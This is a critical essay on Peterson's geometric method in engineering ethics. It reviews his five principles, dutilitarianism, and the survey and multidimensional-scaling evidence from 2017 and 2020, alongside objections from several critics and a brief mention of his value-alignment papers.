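In 2025 Peterson proposed a general theory that he calls *dutilitarianism*, on which rightness depends on both consequences and duties. Seidel (2026), in *How to make progress in moral theory?*, reconstructs the argument, which adapts the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting by putting moral theories in the place of voters. Suppose we want to combine several theories' rankings of three or more acts into one ranking. Four conditions look reasonable:

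- The combined ranking is consistent and covers every pair of acts.
- The order of two acts depends only on how the theories rank those two.
- If every theory prefers one act to another, so does the combined ranking.
- No single theory always gets its way.

No method satisfies all four demands. Peterson thinks it isn't a compromise if one theory always determines the ranking, so he gives up the demand that the ranking cover every pair of acts. Some acts can then fall in a moral gray area, and he argues that degrees of rightness best explain them.

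Seidel replies that the verdicts could always match a theory's without that theory being the reason for them. Keeping a promise might be right because it is a duty, even if utilitarianism happens to recommend it. That is true, but the combined theory would still recommend the terrible things that utilitarianism sometimes recommends, which would disappoint anyone who wanted a compromise in order to avoid them.

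Seidel's better suggestion is that Peterson could drop the second condition instead. The voting rule that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe drops it and produces a complete ranking without degrees of rightness. Seidel also notes that the argument can be reversed, since a theory that needs degrees of rightness has a problem if they make no sense.

Peterson answered his critics in *The dutilitarian compromise and degrees of rightness* (2026). Dutilitarianism is a general theory, which is a large change from 2017, when Peterson avoided such theories. The argument that Seidel reconstructs uses neither paradigm cases nor a map.

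### Has Peterson got rid of weighing?

Shrader-Frechette asks why a clash of principles should make every option "somewhat wrong". She imagines fossil fuel companies appealing to their private costs and benefits while climate scientists appeal to fairness, sustainability and precaution. Surely this clash doesn't make halting climate change partly wrong.

Peterson has a good answer to this example. His Cost-Benefit Principle requires counting the effects on everyone, so a company that counts only its own profits isn't applying it. People can also disagree about a case without it lying in two regions.

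Her general question is harder to answer. In his earlier work, Peterson argued that a plain verdict of "right" doesn't take full account of every moral consideration. But we can acknowledge what we gave up without counting it against the act. For example, someone who breaks a lunch promise to drive an injured stranger to hospital can regret missing the lunch and apologise without having done anything even slightly wrong.

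Shea's objection that weighing returns under other names also applies to the town. Two councillors who disagree about whether the schools are more like Challenger or the car improvements will probably argue about how serious a leak would be and how tight the budget is. They would have the same argument if they openly weighed safety against cost. It would start again if someone proposed the second cost-benefit paradigm. Adding filters to the cost-benefit analysis would only move the argument to a different stage.

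Peterson concludes his Swedish summary of the method by saying that it lets us *balance* conflicting principles rigorously. That is a more modest and believable claim than saying that the method eliminates the need for balancing. The councillors would at least have to put a number on each comparison, and other people could check whether the numbers are consistent.

### Could machines make the comparisons?

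The book suggests that people could eventually delegate the comparisons to computers. Shea doubts that the principles are ready for this, because applying them takes so much judgment.

Peterson returned to the idea in *The value alignment problem* (2019), a paper about how to build autonomous systems whose values match those of humans. The paper keeps all five principles in nearly the same words, along with the Voronoi tessellation. Peterson sees an advantage in not having to give the machine in advance a utility function, which is a formula that scores every outcome. Someone would still have to supply the paradigm cases or the judgments that locate them. Two later papers, *How to measure value alignment in AI* (2024), written with Gärdenfors, and *Aligning Technology with Human Values* (2025), are about measuring alignment rather than deciding which of the five principles governs a choice.

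## Do people's judgments support these five principles?

Peterson ran three surveys for the 2017 book, with more than 1,000 participants in all, to see whether people apply the five principles as his method recommends. Two of the three groups were 583 engineering students at Texas A&M and 240 philosophers. Participants rated how morally similar pairs of cases were and chose the principle that should apply to each case. If their judgments fit the method, they should mostly choose the same principle for cases they find similar.

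Peterson uses multidimensional scaling to turn the ratings into a map. If people rate three cases as equally different from one another, a triangle with equal sides represents the ratings exactly. If a fourth case is just as different from each of the other three, no flat map can get all six distances right. The researcher has to accept some distortion or add a third dimension, which turns the triangle into a pyramid.

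Ten cases make 45 pairs. Peterson writes that an exact map could need up to 44 dimensions, although ten points in ordinary geometry never need more than nine. Both are too many to visualize, so he uses two or three. The axes have no labels, so the researcher has to interpret them afterwards. Peterson suggests that they roughly represent freedom, uncertainty and time, which Shea finds plausible but under-argued.

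### The surveys in the book

Between 30 and 52 students rated each pair of cases, and their ratings typically differed from the average by about one point on a seven-point scale. The students agreed most about the Challenger case, where 89.5% chose the Precautionary Principle. Peterson considers this as close to unanimity as students can get, because they sometimes answer questions without reading them.

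He then checked whether the principle most students chose for each case was also the one whose paradigm case was nearest on the map. It was for eight of the ten cases. In the other two, most students chose precaution, but the cases lay in the regions for sustainability and fairness.

Eight matches out of ten is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Peterson located each paradigm ex post, from the cases for which most students chose that principle. Sustainability and fairness had only one such case each, so those two cases were certain to match. Precaution had four, and two of them did not match.

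The philosophers gave nearly the same similarity ratings as the students, which suggests that the ratings are not arbitrary. Only 41% of the philosophers chose the Sustainability Principle for its own paradigm case, climate change. Peterson suggests that this is because many of them were American and Americans are generally sceptical of climate change. Shea doubts that professional philosophers would judge the case on that basis. Perhaps they knew that climate change also raises questions of fairness and cost.

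### Similar in what respect?

Shrader-Frechette thinks the similarity question makes no sense. Like the philosopher Nelson Goodman, she argues that people cannot say how similar two things are until they know in what respect to compare them. Someone thinking about catastrophes might find the Challenger launch and the SpaceX launchpad alike, because both involve rockets that could explode. Someone thinking about fairness might see little resemblance, because only the launchpad case is about who profits and who bears the risk. If one rates the distance as 2 and the other as 6, the average of 4 describes neither opinion. Lokhorst agrees, and lists more than a hundred virtues, from acceptance to zeal, that people could use to compare two cases.

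In the book, Peterson asks why we should think people can accurately compare cases along dimensions chosen in advance. Shrader-Frechette answers that if they can't, it is hard to see why they would do better with no dimension at all. Peterson replied in 2018 that his critics were unfamiliar with multidimensional scaling, a widely used technique. Researchers who use it often don't tell people in what respect to compare things, because they want to discover which respects people use. For example, people can rate how alike two colours look without further instructions, and hue and lightness emerge as dimensions of the map built from their ratings.

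Peterson's reply shows that such a question can have a meaningful answer. But most people see colours in much the same way, which may not be true of moral problems. The reply contained no new data on this, so Peterson and Verheyen later collected some.

### The 2020 study

Verheyen and Peterson surveyed 475 students on a compulsory engineering ethics course at Texas A&M. They removed 83 who failed an attention check, didn't understand the instructions or admitted making too little effort, which left 392. Each person in the book's student survey had compared only a few pairs, but here everyone rated all 45 pairs of ten cases. For each case, they also chose one of the five principles or "none of the principles listed here".

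Of the 392 students, 173 chose principles first and 219 rated similarity first. The instructions were to ignore accidental factual, physical or historical similarities, but they did not specify what to compare instead. The median student took 26 minutes, less than half a minute for each of the 55 answers, including time to read the cases.

| Case | Intended principle | Share choosing it (principles first / similarity first) | A common alternative |
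|---|---|---|---|
| Car safety improvements | Cost-Benefit | 58% / 68% | Precautionary (27% / 22%) |
| Cost of carbon dioxide | Cost-Benefit | 46% / 55% | Sustainability (33% / 27%) |
| Challenger | Precautionary | 86% / 82% | None (6% / 11%) |
| Trichloroethylene | Precautionary | 86% / 79% | Sustainability (6% / 7%) |
| Ten Mile Creek | Sustainability | 75% / 76% | Cost-Benefit (13% / 10%) |
| Biofuels | Sustainability | 73% / 76% | Cost-Benefit (15% / 14%) |
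| Censorship in China | Autonomy | 83% / 81% | Fairness (10% / 11%) |
| Fracking in Denton | Autonomy | 69% / 78% | Sustainability (12% / 8%) |
| Rural broadband | Fairness | 65% / 66% | Cost-Benefit (19% / 14%) |
| SpaceX launchpad | Fairness | 62% / 59% | Autonomy (17% / 23%) |

The intended principle was the most popular choice for every case. The average student chose it in about seven of the ten cases. Only 9% chose it in all ten, but given the shares in the table, we would expect about 3% to do so if each answer were independent of the others.

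The two cases for each principle lay close together on the map, even for students who rated similarity before reading the definitions. Those students could not have been matching cases to definitions, so this result is the study's best evidence that the five principles reflect distinctions people already make.

The map fits the ratings better than chance would predict. Statisticians call a map's overall error *stress*, and a perfect map has a stress of 0. In three dimensions, the stress was .088, while random numbers gave an average of .140. The cut-off for distinguishing the ratings from random numbers was .092. When Verheyen and Peterson shuffled the real ratings, fewer than one shuffle in a thousand fit as well as the original.

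In two dimensions, however, the cases for autonomy and fairness overlapped. The structure also depended on having two cases per principle. There are 32 ways to pick one case for each principle, and most of the resulting maps did no better than maps made from shuffled ratings. Five cases have only ten distances between them, and a three-dimensional map can fit almost any ten distances fairly well, so this test could easily miss a real pattern. Still, the result suggests that the map mostly shows which cases belong in pairs. It is much less informative about the distances between principles, such as precaution and fairness, which matter for drawing the borders between them.

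All ten cases were also meant to be paradigms, so the study doesn't test the method on unclear cases, the kind it is for.

### How much do the students agree?

Verheyen and Peterson found that the average ratings were extremely stable, with a reliability of .99, where 1 is perfect. They argue that this isn't just a result of having many participants, since the reliability was still .97 with half the students. They take this stability as evidence against Shrader-Frechette. But the average correlation between two students' ratings was only .29 in the group that chose principles first and .23 in the other group.

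These numbers are compatible because an average over many people can be stable even if those people agree only weakly. If the typical correlation between two people is *r*, the standard formula for the reliability of *n* people's average is *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). With 173 students and a correlation of .29, this gives .99. With half as many it gives .97, and with 17 it gives .87, close to the .88 that Verheyen and Peterson found.

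It is even compatible with the situation Shrader-Frechette describes. Suppose half the students compare cases by how catastrophic they are and the other half by how fair they are. If ratings correlate at .58 within each group and at 0 between the groups, the average correlation is about .29. Large random samples would all have nearly the same average, because each would contain roughly equal numbers from both groups, even though no student held the average view.

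Another analysis makes such a clean split unlikely. It fits one map to the whole group but uses weights to stretch or shrink the dimensions for each person. Someone who ignored a dimension would have a weight near zero on it, and the lowest weight anyone had was .76. The students seem to have considered the same things but disagreed about how much each one matters. Shrader-Frechette was probably wrong to say that their answers "don't make logical contact", but the shared map may still describe few of them well.

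The method also needs a lot of people. When Verheyen and Peterson drew random samples of 20 students, between 30% and 50% of the maps failed at least one statistical test. With samples of 80, at most 14% did. An engineering team could not use the method just by rating the cases itself.

### Did the cases give away the answers?

Students chose "none of the principles" only 3% to 4% of the time. This can't show that five principles are enough, because Verheyen and Peterson selected the cases to fit those five. Students would rarely choose "none" for such cases even if other cases required a sixth principle.

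Some of the wording in the cases also helped by hinting at the principles. Besides the Denton case, which echoes the Autonomy Principle, the Chinese case mentions limits on "freedom", the car case includes a question about the most "cost-effective" improvement, and the biofuels case describes what could be "sustainably achieved". Even students who had not seen the principles could have paired Denton with China because both descriptions mention freedom.

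Lokhorst suspects that the five principles are just fashionable topics in engineering ethics, familiar to anyone who studies it. Verheyen and Peterson answer that the students who rated similarity first had no previous exposure to the principles. But all were taking an engineering ethics course, so they may well have come across the topics. A better test would use cases that outsiders collected, perhaps from a year of news stories, and ask people to give their own reasons before they saw any list of principles.

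Shrader-Frechette thinks the thin case descriptions may also invalidate the book's surveys. The climate case contains little beyond a short quotation about how much humans have increased emissions. Besides the facts about who caused the problem and who will suffer, she would add that the benefits of acting on climate change exceed the costs, and that unchecked warming could shrink most poor countries' economies by as much as 73% by 2100, which threatens their self-determination. People who knew this might have chosen the Cost-Benefit or Autonomy Principle.

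The 2020 study gives her some support, since about half the students chose the Cost-Benefit Principle when they read a description of climate change in dollar terms. But roughly 30% still chose sustainability, so the description did not fully determine their answers. Every description leaves something out, and researchers could measure how much this matters by giving different groups different versions of the same case. Until they do, the surveys mainly show how people classify a short text.

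### Why five?

A good map is not enough to support Peterson's claim that the five principles are necessary and jointly sufficient, since the geometry would work just as well with four or six. Lokhorst asks why Peterson didn't use a technique such as factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying factors that could explain many correlated answers. This would have let the data influence the number of principles, but it would not have settled the matter, since the factors would still depend on which cases people had rated.

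There is some evidence that five principles are too many. Because autonomy and fairness overlapped in two dimensions, Verheyen and Peterson acknowledge that someone might prefer a simpler space with four principles. They add that it may be hard to write one principle that captures intuitions about both autonomy and fairness without bringing in the other values. That is a reasonable defence of keeping the two apart, but it doesn't show that both are necessary. Researchers could test whether a principle is necessary by removing it from the list and seeing whether people switch to "none" or pick another principle.

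Sufficiency is harder to establish, because a single new case could refute it, as the book admits when it allows for revising the list.

### Could a single principle explain the ratings?

Verheyen and Peterson also use their results to argue against theories with only one principle. They argue that if people judged similarity by Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that you should act only on a policy that everyone could follow, people would rate all the cases that satisfy it as fully alike and as completely different from the cases that violate it. The ratings were not polarized in this way, so several principles explain them better.

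This argument assumes that someone with a single principle can compare cases only by whether the acts are right or wrong. A utilitarian may think it wrong both to break a lunch promise for no reason and to launch a faulty shuttle, but she needn't find the two morally alike, since one spoils a lunch and the other kills seven people. If she compared cases only by the size of the loss, acts that cause losses of 0, 40 and 100 units would be 40, 60 and 100 units apart. Every case would then fall on one line, whereas the students' ratings needed three dimensions. But she can also consider how likely a harm is, how soon it would come and how many people would share it, and each of these could add a dimension.

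Another problem is that averaging can make all-or-nothing judgments look graded. If 60% of students rate a pair of cases as 1 and 40% rate it as 7, the average is a moderate 3.4, although every rating was extreme. In one of their own analyses, Verheyen and Peterson gave a pair 1 point if a student chose the same principle for both cases and 0 points otherwise. When they averaged these scores across students, the resulting map closely resembled the map from the similarity ratings. So graded averages don't show that individuals make graded judgments, and they don't rule out that each person applies a single principle to each case.

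### From what people think to what is right

Mill and Kant could reply that they were describing what makes acts right, not how engineering students compare them. Verheyen and Peterson accept Hume's Law, which says that purely descriptive premises never imply what anyone ought to do. They think surveys can still help indirectly, for instance by checking whether people are consistent. Someone who rates two cases as nearly identical but applies different principles to them seems to violate Aristotle's rule that like cases should be treated alike. However, the check doesn't show which judgment to change, and a person can consistently apply a bad principle.

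They also want to use the ratings to analyse new cases. To do so, they assume that people's similarity judgments are reasonably accurate on average. In the book, Peterson calls it "fairly likely" that most of us get most comparisons approximately right, but he declines to say whether majority opinion is a good guide to the morally correct opinion. Shrader-Frechette finds this incoherent. The two positions are compatible if people are better at comparing cases than at judging what to do in them. That might be true, but Peterson would need to give some reason to believe it.

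Averaging removes only the errors that cancel out. Suppose the true distance between two cases is 2. If students err in random directions, the average of enough ratings will be close to 2. If they all overlook the same thing, such as the fact that nobody asked the villagers of Boca Chica for their consent, the average might be 4, and adding more students would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong number. The class in the 2020 study was 78% male, and nearly nine in ten students were between 18 and 25. Philosophers gave similar ratings in the earlier survey, which makes it less likely that the students missed something only young engineers would miss, but people who live beside a launchpad might notice something that both groups overlooked.

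Even accurate comparisons would show only which paradigm case a new case most resembles, not whether the principle attached to that paradigm is correct. If the Precautionary Principle is the wrong lesson to draw from Challenger, the more accurately people recognise similar cases, the more reliably they will apply the wrong principle to them.
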